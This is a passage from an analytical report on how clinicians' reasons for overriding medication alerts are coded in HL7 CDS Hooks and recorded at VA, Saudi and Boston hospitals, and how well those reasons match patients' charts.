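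A direct test would not take much work. Two coders who did not help build the taxonomy could each sort the same few hundred reasons, and the researchers could publish one kappa for the six domains and another for the 28 subdomains. Agreement would probably be better on the domains because there are fewer of them, although the vaccination and side-effect cases cross domain boundaries. The coders should also see the alert that prompted each reason, because the 2024 team found some reasons hard to interpret without it, as an entry like "per protocol" probably would be.

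A high kappa also would not show that a patient's reason was recorded correctly. The taxonomy gives "Patient concerned about side effects" the same code whether a doctor enters it or the patient chooses it in an app. The patient's report is first-hand, but the doctor may have misunderstood the patient's reason or shortened it to fit the list.

### How a reason travels as data

Many hospitals get some of their decision support from outside companies, which need to know what happened to their advice. Health Level Seven (HL7), which sets standards for health data, publishes CDS Hooks, a standard format for exchanging this advice and feedback. A *hook* is an event in the record system, such as opening a chart or ordering a test. When it occurs, the record system contacts the outside service, which can reply with a *card* containing a short message, suggested actions and a list of override reasons.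 According to HL7's *Change Log*, version 2.0 added override reasons and the feedback message that returns them to the service.

Boxwala and colleagues built a sample card that warns of a patient's stroke risk and recommends apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. It offers three override reasons: "Contraindication: GI bleeding", "Medication is expensive" and "Other". If the doctor chose the first and typed a comment, the record system could send back a message like this one, with the time and the comment invented for illustration:

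```
{
  "feedback": [{
    "card": "9828abd9-bde8-445e-879b-c8675ff20832",
    "outcome": "overridden",
    "overrideReason": {
      "reason": { "code": "contraindication-to-recommendation" },
      "userComment": "Stomach bleed in March"
    },
    "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-24T10:42:00Z"
  }]
}
```

The long string identifies the card, so the service can match the answer to the advice it gave. A full message would also name the list that the code comes from. HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model* requires the outcome to be either "accepted" or "overridden", and an override reason to contain a code, a comment or both. The reason is optional. In *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, Vetter (2020) told other developers that a record system can report an override without one, for instance when the user looked at the card and dismissed it.

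The override reason can hold only one code. If a patient objected to both the price and the side effects of a drug, the doctor would have to choose one as the code and could record the other only in the comment. Analysts who count only codes would therefore undercount reasons that tend to be secondary.

The code also leaves out the bleeding, because it records only "contraindication" and the detail was in the text on the button. Informants who knew the standard recommended a more flexible data type, CodeableConcept, which can hold one or more codes for the same concept and a plain description. The type now in use, Coding, holds one code. Even with the flexible type, Boxwala and colleagues expected analysts to receive only the broad code. A service that kept copies of its cards might recover the wording from them, unless two buttons on the same card shared a code. The workgroup also considered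 linking the reason to the relevant entry in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis of bleeding. This would give reviewers something to check, but it would mean extra work for software developers and for the clinicians choosing the entry.

### Choosing a home for the codes

Two systems can exchange override reasons reliably only if each category has a permanent identifier in a published list, called a code system. The workgroup decided to assign codes to the 28 subdomains rather than to the button labels, because each new alert may need new buttons and a list of labels would keep growing.

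The workgroup considered two large existing code systems, LOINC and SNOMED CT. LOINC identifies tests and observations, and its codes work like questions ("What is the result of this laboratory test?"). Override reasons are more like answers, so informants preferred SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical concepts. But adding concepts to SNOMED CT takes several steps, and nobody had yet tried the subdomains in a working hospital. The workgroup recommended first registering the subdomains in HL7's own terminology collection, which is quicker, then testing and revising them before proposing them for SNOMED CT. However, codes in HL7's collection are of little use outside systems that follow HL7 standards.

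Hospitals already use codes in quality reporting to record why a patient did not receive recommended care, so that a doctor who had a good reason to withhold a drug isn't counted as having forgotten it. Most of the workgroup's subdomains had no equivalent among these codes, known as the QI-Core negation reasons, although the workgroup had expected a close match. The codes that did overlap often differed in scope. "Procedure contraindicated" is narrower than the workgroup's category, which also covers drugs. "Drug declined by patient - patient beliefs" is broader in one respect, since the workgroup's category is limited to cultural and religious reasons. A doctor who declines to prescribe a recommended drug may therefore have to explain the decision twice, once when overriding the alert and once for the quality report, using codes that don't match.

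### HL7's version of the taxonomy

HL7 took up the taxonomy within months. HL7's *Non-Adherence Reason Codes* (2025), dated 15 December, is part of a draft of CDS Hooks version 3.0.0 and credits the AHRQ report as its origin. It contains 35 codes: one for each of the six domains and 28 subdomains, plus "Patient refuses/declines (no context given)". HL7 marks the list as for trial use, at maturity level 1.

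HL7 kept the subdomain names almost word for word but added its own definitions, some of which change the meaning. The workgroup's example for "Patient has indication/order for intended action" is a doctor who orders a second CT scan soon after the first. An alert questions the repeat, but she goes ahead because the patient has new symptoms. HL7 defines this code to mean that the *recommended* action is already indicated or ordered, which makes the advice redundant. A developer going by the name would use the code for the repeat scan, not for a reminder to order a scan that the doctor has already ordered, which is what the definition covers.

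The code for weighing risk and benefit has a similar problem. The workgroup's sample wording includes both "Risks outweigh benefits" and "Benefits outweigh risks", but HL7 defines the code only as a judgement that the risks of the action outweigh its benefits. That definition does not clearly cover a doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs because the benefit is worth the risk, although this is among the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts.

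HL7 also drew up a shorter list of 12 codes for clinicians to choose from during care, made up of the six domains and six of the more specific codes within them. A clinician whose patient can't afford a drug could correctly choose "Recommendation is not convenient or feasible" or "Recommended action is too costly or not covered by insurance", because the second is a special case of the first. If half the clinicians chose each, a count of the cost code would miss half the cases. The short list in HL7 (2025) also includes "Patient refuses/declines", which the workgroup had kept apart from its main taxonomy to discourage its use, and it has the long category names that the workgroup thought unsuitable for a screen.

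These faults can be fixed, and the codes are still at an early stage. By 24 November 2026, HL7 was preparing version 3.0.0 for release, according to its *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026). The working text of that version, in HL7's *CDSHooks Response (Logical Definition)*, still uses the simpler Coding type for override reasons and doesn't prescribe a list of them, although it requires a card's urgency to come from a fixed set of codes. A company can therefore follow the standard fully and keep using its own override reasons.

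The workgroup wanted pilots in several kinds of health system, including rural hospitals and clinics for low-income patients, and with tools that patients use themselves. No health system appears to have published such a pilot by late 2026. Separate lists also continue to appear within the federal government. CDC (2026), the national public health agency, has its own code system of override reasons for its opioid-prescribing guideline. The code system is dated 23 August 2026, eight months after HL7's list.

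## From a required text box to a menu at the US Veterans Affairs hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In the early 2000s, a prescriber who overrode a serious drug-interaction alert in its record system had to type a reason into an empty box instead of picking one from a list. The software sent the text to the pharmacist checking the order. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined these comments at six VA medical centres between July 2003 and June 2004 to see whether they helped the pharmacist.

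### A required box that accepted a space

The VA graded drug interactions as "critical" or "significant". Only critical alerts required a reason for an override, and most alerts graded significant had no text box for one. Prescribers overrode 291,890 alerts across both grades. They gave no reason for 53% of the critical overrides, despite the requirement. Grizzle and colleagues suspected that the software accepted a press of the space bar or Enter key as a reason.

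The paper probably swapped the shares of critical and significant alerts. It reports that 72% of alerts were critical, which can't be right because prescribers would then have typed about 97,000 reasons for critical alerts, and the paper's own table has only 45,865 overrides with any reason. The figures fit if 28% of alerts were critical and 72% were significant. The 53% isn't affected, since it is a share of critical overrides only.

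Some comments also ended up beside the wrong alert. If any alert in an ordering session was critical, the software asked for one comment and copied it to all the other alerts in that session. A doctor's sensible comment about warfarin could therefore be recorded as her reason for overriding an alert about a different pair of drugs. This copying may explain why 4% of the significant overrides had any reason recorded.

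Grizzle and colleagues did not ask prescribers why they left the box blank, but suggested that prescribers may have assumed the pharmacist could read the chart, thought the alert unimportant, or seen it as a private reminder rather than a way to send a message. Confusion may also have contributed, since a prescriber who doesn't understand a warning will struggle to explain why it doesn't matter. In *9 Factors that Influence Prescribers' Response to Alerts at the Point-of-Care*, Russ describes later fieldwork at a VA centre in the Midwest, where 30 prescribers were observed for nearly 103 hours as they dealt with 320 alerts. Of the 30, 21 showed confusion about why alerts had appeared.

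### What counted as useful

After merging duplicate comments about the same pair of drugs, Grizzle and colleagues had 15,848 entries. Two raters sorted them into 14 categories and judged whether each would help a pharmacist decide if the order was safe. To count as useful, a comment had to show that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had taken steps to limit the harm.

| Category | Useful? | Overrides |
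|---|---|---|
| No reason given | No | 246,025 |
| Patient has been taking the combination | Depends | 13,246 |
| Aware of the interaction, no explanation | No | 8,380 |
| Monitoring | Yes | 7,497 |
| Clinical justification that the raters could not substantiate | No | 6,020 |
| Anything else | Depends | 3,274 |
| Route of administration, such as a skin cream | Yes | 3,267 |
| Prescriber will act, such as by changing the dose | Yes | 3,147 |
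| Harm unlikely in this patient, for instance because of dose or timing | Depends | 1,495 |
| Irrelevant, sarcastic or incomprehensible | No | 1,001 |
| A specialist recommended one of the drugs | No | 941 |
| Patient no longer takes one of the drugs | Yes | 717 |
| Refill of one of the drugs | No | 669 |
| Short-term use | Depends | 521 |

(The counts add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some comments fell into two categories.)

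For the "depends" categories, the wording of the comment mattered. The raters rejected a comment that the patient had been on both drugs for two years, but accepted the same comment with "no problems" added. About half of the comments in that category mentioned tolerance. For short-term use, the raters considered the drug itself, because even a few days of use can be risky if a harmful dose is only slightly higher than an effective one.

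By these rules, 20% of critical overrides had a useful reason, with blanks counted as not useful. When prescribers did write something about a critical alert, the raters found it useful about 43% of the time. So in most of the overrides without a useful reason, the prescriber had left the text box empty.

The raters had no access to patients' charts, so their ratings of usefulness don't measure accuracy, follow-through or appropriateness. A promise to repeat a blood test counted as useful whether or not anyone repeated it. "Taking for gout" did not count as useful, although it was probably true, because it explains why the patient needs the drug but not why the combination is safe.

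The raters agreed on almost 92% of their first judgements, but the first-round kappa was only 0.42. If both figures describe the same judgements, the raters would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance, which can happen when most items get the same label. After the raters discussed their differences, the overall kappa for usefulness reached 0.86.

Typed reasons can be easier to sort than that first round suggests. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (2015) covers more than 1,150 different comments from prescribers who had ordered drugs outside their hospital's approved list. A pharmacist and a physician sorted them into nine categories with a kappa of 0.989, though sorting comments by topic is probably easier than judging whether they would reassure a pharmacist. Prescribers can also type remarks that no list anticipates. Some VA comments, for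 example, pointed out that one of the "interacting" drugs was a cream. The VA later largely corrected this fault in its alerts.

### Testing a menu against the box

Grizzle and colleagues suggested drop-down menus as a remedy but did not test one. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested one in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, with 20 prescribers in a simulated record system. Each prescriber used both the VA's existing design, which had a text box, and a new design with a set list of reasons.

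*Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Fourteen physicians, four clinical pharmacists and two nurse practitioners from one VA medical centre worked through three scenarios about fictional primary-care patients using one alert design, then repeated them with the other at least two weeks later. Half of them used the old design first.

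The scenarios could produce 19 alerts: 11 for drug interactions, five for allergies and three for poor kidney function. In one task, a patient with osteoarthritis asks for more ibuprofen, which he has taken for years, and the renewal sets off several warnings. The researchers decided in advance when prescribers should override an alert and when they should change the dose, cancel the new drug or stop an old one.

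The 2015 study also used preset criteria to assess whether the override reasons for allergy and interaction alerts were clinically appropriate. The number of appropriate reasons rose by a median of 3.0 with the new design (interquartile range 3.0, P < 0.0001). Prescribers also rated the new design as more efficient, although five had trouble finding the new override mechanism at first and three thought the alert could not be overridden.

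Because the same people handled the same cases both times, differences between doctors or patients can't explain the gain. But the menu was only one of many changes, which Russ and colleagues acknowledge they tested as a package. They also put the warnings into a table, added details of past drug reactions, and showed each alert once, whereas the old system repeated most alerts when the prescriber signed the order.

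One of those changes, disabling the "Accept" button until the prescriber entered a justification, makes the gain especially hard to interpret. If the simulated text box accepted a space as an answer, as the real one apparently did, the new design would have produced more appropriate reasons just by blocking blanks. A text box that rejected blanks might have done as well. The outcome was also a count, so it could rise if prescribers gave more reasons, even if the average reason was no better.

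The prescribers were probably more attentive than usual, because they knew the researchers were comparing two designs and they had to think aloud in two of the three scenarios. The researchers saw nobody click past an alert without examining it, so the experiment can't show how a menu works for someone who just wants to dismiss the alert.

The VA has continued to change this part of its software. A VA manual records that an October 2024 update added "ORCL Override Reasons" to the system's options. According to WorldVistA's *Local Order Checking*, a help page for the VA's record software, whether the system requires a reason depends on the level of danger each site has assigned to the alert.

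### A required menu in two Saudi hospitals

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where physicians had to select a reason from a menu each time they overrode an alert. They overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. In 37.7% of those overrides, they chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected", which let them avoid giving a reason, as pressing the space bar did at the VA.

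Most of the other options named who had dealt with the alert, such as "Physician Addressed" or "Pharmacist Clinical Judgement". The menu had no option for an intentional duplicate, although four in five alerts warned of a duplicate drug. The system could issue several of these warnings when a physician combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin.

Physicians selected "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times, but they overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts. At least 19,510 of those selections must have been for other kinds of alert. The true number is probably much higher, because the minimum would be correct only if physicians had chosen this reason for every interaction alert they overrode.

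Physicians entered text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and most of it was nonsense. But some of the other entries were more informative than any reason on the menu. In one, a physician explained that the patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so the clinic had supplied all the prescriptions that day.

Although the recorded reasons were poor, two clinical pharmacists who reviewed 307 overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. They sampled similar numbers from most alert types, so this is not an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. The study recommends removing the "no reason" option. That would raise completion to 100%, but many physicians would presumably switch to "Physician Approved Override", which is hardly more informative.

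### Does a menu help people state a reason, or suggest one?

A menu could improve the reasons that prescribers record by saving them the trouble of putting their thinking into words, or by showing them an acceptable answer that played no part in their decision.

A current menu shows how the second could happen. Ensora Health's *Select Drug Review Override Reason* (2025), a guide to prescribing software, lists four options: "Not clinically significant", "Patient has taken combination without a problem", "Benefits outweigh risks" and "Other", which opens a box for notes. A VA doctor might have typed "already on both" in the old text box, and Grizzle's raters would have failed that comment because it does not mention tolerance. On the newer menu, the closest option adds "without a problem", so she would pass even if she had never asked the patient about side effects.

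Prescribers appear to make more promises when a menu offers them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports on a hospital with such a menu, where physicians overrode 6,551 interaction alerts. They said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of cases and adjust the dose in 27.1%, and typed their own reason in only 0.6%. At the VA, where prescribers had to compose their own comments, at most 23% of the overrides with a comment mentioned monitoring or another action by the prescriber. The hospitals and alerts were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. The menu may have prompted the additional promises, or busy VA doctors may have intended to monitor and not bothered to type it.

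To find out whether prescribers select their own reason or borrow one from the menu, researchers could ask some of them for their reason before showing them the menu, then check whether they select the same one. Others should see only the menu, because having to explain a decision first may change what people choose. Russ and colleagues measured whether the reasons were appropriate, but a reason borrowed from the menu can also be appropriate. Their method could be adapted, because prescribers thought aloud on video in two of the scenarios. Researchers could compare what prescribers said before opening the menu with what they then selected.

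Another test would be to vary the menu at random, for example by removing "will monitor" for half of the prescribers. If they really intend to monitor, many should choose "other" and type it. If they mostly switch to "benefits outweigh risks", that would suggest they were looking for any acceptable answer, though some may just dislike typing. With fictional patients, researchers could also include a plainly false option, such as past tolerance of a drug the patient has never taken, and count how often prescribers select it. The experiment would need four versions to separate the effect of the menu from the effect of blocking blanks: a menu and a text box, each with and without the option of leaving the answer blank.

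How much the difference matters depends on who reads the reason. If the patient really has tolerated both drugs, the pharmacist can use that fact even if the doctor only thought of it on seeing the list. But the entry would mislead the team maintaining the alerts about why the doctor dismissed the warning. A false entry is worse for the pharmacist than a blank, because she knows to check with the prescriber when the reason is blank, while a false "without a problem" may persuade her that she doesn't need to.

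## Checking "will monitor" against patient charts in Boston

A pharmacist who reads "will monitor" beside a risky prescription can't tell whether anyone will order the test. Slight and colleagues read patients' charts in Boston to find out how often someone ordered it.

Prescribers at the 36 primary care practices in the study saw 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011 and overrode 14,966 of them. The hospital network had already removed many alerts it considered unimportant, so the remaining ones should have deserved attention. From the prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers picked the 62 with the highest override rates. They drew eight overrides at random for each, so the resulting 496 were not a random sample of all overrides.

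### Two stages of review

In the first stage, a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged the overrides mainly by the drugs involved. It rejected overrides for pairs it considered too dangerous to combine, such as sildenafil and nitroglycerin, which together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The panel judged 158 overrides inappropriate and 338 appropriate.

In the second stage, Slight, a pharmacist, read the charts for all 338 appropriate overrides from the date of the alert, to see whether the prescribers had done what they said they would do in their recorded reasons. The study's kappa of 0.84 comes from this chart review, although Poly and colleagues list it as agreement about appropriateness. Slight and colleagues report no kappa for the panel's judgements.

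| Recorded reason | Overrides | Charts reviewed | What the reviewer looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | Test ordered within a set time | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | Dose changed as advised or, if the alert gave no dose, monitoring and any change needed | 21 (60.0%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | Five half-lives of the newer drug | 63 (80.8%) |
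| "Other", nothing typed | 80 | 80 | A possible reason in the notes | 70 (87.5%) |
| "Other" with text, no reasonable alternatives, or several reasons | 36 | 24 | Depended on the reason | 17 |
| Total | 496 | 338 | | 214 (63.3%) |

(The 24 and 17 in the second-last row are what remains after subtracting the other rows from the totals.)

The recorded reason seems to have affected the first stage too. The panel rejected 97 of the 218 "will monitor" overrides and 49 of the 84 "will adjust dose" overrides, but none of the 78 marked "already tolerated" and none of the 80 marked "other" with nothing typed. This pattern would be very unlikely if the panel had considered only the drugs. The study's rules sent the last two groups on to chart review, apparently whatever the drugs were. A doctor who prescribed a dangerous pair could therefore have the override classed as appropriate by choosing "already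 tolerated", even though the panel would have rejected it if marked "will monitor".

This makes it hard to interpret the overall finding that 68.2% of overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues also list a study by Nanji and colleagues that covers the same three years and has the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts. In that study, reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate. The two studies probably drew on much the same alerts, so most of the gap must come from differences in criteria and sampling.

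### 43 tests after 121 promises

The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of promises to monitor that prescribers kept:

0.355 ± 1.96 × √(0.355 × 0.645 / 121) = 0.355 ± 0.085

The interval runs from 27% to 44%, which is somewhat too narrow because the formula treats the 121 overrides as independent, and a doctor who forgets one test is more likely to forget another. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of overrides per doctor and ρ is the correlation between overrides by the same doctor. With invented values of m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the interval would run from 24% to 47%. Prescribers in this sample therefore probably kept fewer than half of their promises to monitor, at least by the study's definition of monitoring.

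That definition was narrow. For most drugs, someone had to order a particular laboratory test in time, such as a digoxin level within two weeks, a cyclosporine level within eight weeks or a creatine kinase test within twelve. Creatine kinase is a sign of muscle damage, which statins can cause, particularly alongside certain other drugs. Many doctors ask patients on statins about muscle pain and order the test only if they report some. A doctor who did this with a patient who had no pain would have failed the criterion. Interactions between statins and a group of blood-pressure drugs accounted for 72 of the 496 overrides, more than any other combination of drug classes, so many of the 78 failures could be of this kind, but Slight and colleagues do not break them down by test.

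The criterion was generous in one respect, because someone only had to order the test. If the patient never went to the laboratory, that did not count against the doctor.

The 35.5% also excludes the 97 promises to monitor that the panel had already rejected. The researchers didn't check those charts, although these promises involved the most dangerous pairs, for which monitoring might matter most. The rate for all 218 promises could be anywhere from 20%, if prescribers kept none of the 97, to 64%, if they kept them all.

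Doctors kept promises to adjust the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%), though with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 44% to 76%. The criterion was also looser, because when the alert recommended no particular dose, monitoring the patient without changing the dose counted as keeping the promise if no change was needed.

Slight and colleagues report that prescribers carried out "the desired action" in 63.3% of the 338 cases, which overstates how often they kept promises. The 214 successes include 63 patients who met the time criterion for tolerance, and must also include at least 63 of the blank "other" entries to reach that total. Neither group involved a promised action. Among cases with either of the two kinds of promise, prescribers followed through in 64 of 156, or 41%.

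### The abstract and the 78 tolerant patients

Slight and colleagues write in their abstract that providers reported earlier use of both drugs "despite no evidence to confirm this" in 78 overrides (15.7%). But 78 is the total number of times prescribers chose that code. According to the results section, 63 of those 78 met the criterion, so at most 15 overrides (3% of the sample) lacked supporting evidence.

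The most likely explanation is that the authors mistakenly used the total for the code when reporting its failures. This fits their discussion section, where they write only that "some providers" chose the code when the chart held no sign of earlier use.

A second possible explanation, which would be more damaging, is that Slight counted the five half-lives forward from the new order. She read each chart from the date of the alert, and the published criterion does not specify when the half-lives had to begin or end. If she did count forward, a patient could meet the criterion without having taken the drugs together before the alert. The abstract and the 80.8% could then both be correct, but the 80.8% would not be evidence that the doctor's statement was true when the doctor made it.

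Even if the count ended at the alert, some patients could pass easily. Sildenafil has a half-life of about four hours, so five half-lives add up to less than a day. Many men take it only occasionally, and a man who had taken one tablet weeks earlier, at a different time of day from his other drug, would have had little chance to show that he tolerated the combination.

### Finding a reason for a blank

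Prescribers chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times. In six of these, they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug, and in four that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs. The reviewer searched the notes for the 80 cases without an explanation and found "a potential reason" in 70. Slight and colleagues suggest that prescribers may have had good clinical reasons even when they didn't type an explanation.

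In 47 of the 80 cases, the chart showed that the patient had been prescribed both drugs together before. The same picklist included a similar reason, "Patient has already tolerated combination". If this was the doctors' reason, it is odd that they chose "other". They may not have read the list, or they may have been unsure how well the patients had done on the drugs. The earlier prescriptions may also have played no part in their decisions.

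A reviewer who searches a long chart for something that could justify a prescription will often find it. The published criteria cover the four specific codes but not "other", so readers cannot tell how good a potential reason had to be. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers could have mixed in charts of patients whose doctors had accepted the alert and cancelled the order. If the reviewer had found a potential reason to override in most of those charts too, the 87.5% would be weak evidence of what the doctors were thinking.

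Another test would use the 18 overrides for which doctors typed an explanation. Someone could hide the explanations, ask a reviewer to infer each one from the notes, and compare the answers. Eighteen cases are few, but frequent wrong guesses would suggest that the reviewer was also supplying her own reasons where the doctor had typed nothing. Without such a test, the 70 cases are evidence that the chart often contained something that might justify the override, but much weaker evidence that it was the doctor's reason.

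### Does an unkept promise mean an insincere one?

The 78 missing tests could mean that many prescribers never meant to monitor and clicked the code to get past the screen. Slight and colleagues raise the possibility that some prescribers chose codes at random to proceed.

The alert's layout gives some support to this suspicion, because a doctor who firmly intended to test the patient's blood could have ordered the test from the alert, before she could forget.

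But there are many innocent ways to end up without a test. The doctor may have planned to order it at the next visit and forgotten. She may have stopped the drug after three days because of a rash, so that no test was needed. The patient may have had the test at a hospital outside the network, which Slight and colleagues acknowledge their records could miss. Or the doctor may have decided later that the interaction was too minor to justify a blood test. That is often a reasonable view of drug alerts: in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 for drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. (Boston's alerts had been through more filtering, so the share there was presumably higher.)

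A little algebra shows how much the answer depends on things nobody measured. Let *s* be the share of promises that are sincere and *k* the probability that a doctor keeps a sincere one. Let *b* be the probability that a test takes place after an insincere promise anyway, for example because a patient on warfarin was due for a routine clotting test. The observed rate of monitoring, *r*, is then

r = sk + (1 − s)b, which gives s = (r − b) / (k − b)

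With r = 0.355, if doctors keep 90% of their sincere promises and 10% of insincere ones are followed by a test anyway, then only 32% of the promises were sincere. If doctors keep just half of their sincere promises and the 10% stays the same, 64% were sincere. If they keep 35.5%, every promise could have been sincere. If 35.5% of these patients would have had the test regardless, the observed rate is compatible with none of the promises being sincere.

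Researchers could estimate *b* from charts like the ones Slight read by checking how often patients had the same tests, within the same time limits, when the doctor had given a different reason, such as "already tolerated". If about a third of those patients had the tests too, a pharmacist could learn nothing from "will monitor" about whether the patient would be monitored.

Estimating *k* is harder because it requires knowing which promises were sincere. A trial of reminders would help. A week after doctors chose "will monitor", the hospital could send half of them a reminder with a test order ready to sign. A large rise in testing would suggest that forgetting was a common cause, although some doctors who had never planned a test might also sign the order.

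Whether a doctor forgets a test or never planned it, the patient goes without it, so a pharmacist should not assume that "will monitor" means monitoring has been arranged. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Reminders and ready-made orders help a doctor who forgets, but if she clicks the code only to clear the screen, showing her fewer pointless alerts may work better.

### How far the Boston figure reaches

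The 62 prescribers were extreme cases from a network of 1,718. People who override nearly every alert may also be careless about the reasons they give, in which case ordinary prescribers would do the monitoring they promised more often. But the high overriders may instead have been treating complicated patients who needed risky drug combinations and had frequent blood tests anyway, and then ordinary prescribers would follow through less often. A comparison sample of prescribers with average override rates would have helped settle this.

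Results also differed by profession. The reviewer found what she was looking for in 47% of the charts for staff physicians' overrides (67 of 143), 83% for nurses' (49 of 59) and 97% for medical assistants' (33 of 34). These figures combine all the override reasons, and Slight and colleagues did not adjust for the mix, so the differences don't show that medical assistants were more likely than physicians to follow through on what they said they would do. Someone who mostly renewed old prescriptions and chose "already tolerated" would score well without having promised any action.

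No later study appears to have repeated the check for interaction alerts in primary care. Nine of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, including the Boston one, listed "will monitor" among the reasons for overriding interaction alerts. The review compared override rates, reasons and appropriateness, but not whether clinicians followed through. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which used data from 2020, concluded from the recorded reasons that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58% of the alerts, but did not check whether they did so.

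Other studies have examined what happened after an alert, but not whether clinicians kept their promises to monitor. *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug-drug interaction alerts* (Miller, Boro and colleagues, 2011) followed 18 months of hospital admissions at one VA centre and examined what prescribers and pharmacists did and whether warfarin harmed the patients. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and colleagues, 2020), which included two of Slight's co-authors, examined overrides in a newly installed commercial record system. Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Among patients who received the drugs, harm followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Nobody seems to have compared harm after kept and unkept promises to monitor, which would show how much the missing tests matter to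 patients.

The closest recent figure for follow-through is 56%, from the 2025 study of antibiotic alerts. This is higher than the Boston figure, but the options were different, and a decision about an antibiotic usually takes effect within days.

The blood-pressure trial in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* took place in the same Boston network in 2021 and 2022, and its results show why follow-through shouldn't be judged from the alert screen alone. Doctors who accepted the alert's recommendations placed the suggested orders in a basket but still had to sign them, and they signed only 32.5% of the blood-test orders. The trial also counted orders that doctors placed elsewhere in the record system, and it had a control group whose doctors never saw the alert. Doctors placed and signed orders in line with the recommendations for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and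 34.6% in the control group. Some doctors apparently left the alert and acted on it later by another route. The control figure shows how much of the recommended care would have happened without any alert, which the 2013 study could not show for its 43 tests.

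## Allergy and intensive-care alerts: comparing reasons with records

Slight and colleagues had to look for a test after the alert to check whether prescribers had kept a promise to monitor. Reasons for overriding allergy alerts are easier to check, because most of the relevant facts are already in the record when the alert appears. The software compares each new order with the patient's list of allergies and warns the prescriber if the drug, or a related one, is on it. Prescribers often override the warning because the patient has taken the drug without trouble since the reaction. A hospital's records show which doses the patient received there.

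### "Inaccurate warning" in intensive care

Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, studied six intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital between June and November 2016. Clinicians who overrode an alert could skip giving a reason or choose from up to six, depending on the type of alert: "Benefit outweighs risk", "Does not apply to patient", "Patient tolerated before", "Per protocol", "Will monitor" and "Inaccurate warning". Those who chose a code could not add a comment.

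The researchers hoped to use the override reason "Inaccurate warning" to find alerts the hospital could fix or remove. Clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%), and the researchers reviewed the 93 that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions.

| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate | What made an override inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) | The patient had a recorded immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since and was not going through desensitisation (planned exposure to build up tolerance) |
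| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) | The published literature did not support the dose, or the dose took no proper account of the patient's weight or poor kidney function |
| Interaction | 15 | 0 | The two drugs put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) | |

A pharmacist and a research assistant judged each case from the chart (kappa 0.87), and a physician settled disagreements. They generally called an override inappropriate if the alert was relevant, accurate and concerned a possible harm to the patient. Most other studies also count an override of a correct alert as appropriate if the doctor had good grounds for going ahead. In this study, "appropriate" came close to meaning that the alert was wrong about the patient, so the 66% is nearly a measure of the code's accuracy.

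The 93 selections of the code came from only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts in these units, and 19 of those 22 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. One resident made 24 of the selections but used the code for only 39% of their overrides. Rehr and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians chose the code on purpose, since someone who only wanted to clear the screen would probably have used it more often or skipped the question. That inference is fair, but about a quarter of the selections came from one resident, so the results depend heavily on what that resident meant by "inaccurate".

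The code also missed most of the alerts worth fixing. The 48 allergy overrides came from roughly 1,550 allergy alerts. If even half of those alerts were unhelpful, the 40 appropriate overrides identified about 5% of the unhelpful ones. A maintenance team could use the code to find examples of faulty alerts, but not to estimate how many there are.

### What "inaccurate" seems to have meant

In 5 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, a false match between ingredients had triggered the alert. One patient's allergy entry for heparin, a blood thinner, included the salt water it came in, so the system flagged a potassium drip made with salt water. Someone had recorded another patient's severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, so the system flagged amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

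In 30 others, the patient had tolerated the drug since the recorded reaction. The clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning", although "Patient tolerated before" describes these cases exactly. Their choice is defensible, because a warning about an allergy that the patient no longer has, or never had, is inaccurate. But the software had correctly found the drug on the allergy list, and the list needed correcting. A technician who took the code to mean a software fault would have looked for the error in the software instead of the list.

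Clinicians changed only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care. The hospital's previous record system had made corrections easier because a doctor who overrode an alert on the grounds that the patient did not have the allergy could delete the entry at that point. Rehr and colleagues suggest that the newer system should offer the same option. Without it, the entry stays on the list after the doctor calls the alert inaccurate, and the next order for the drug may trigger the alert again.

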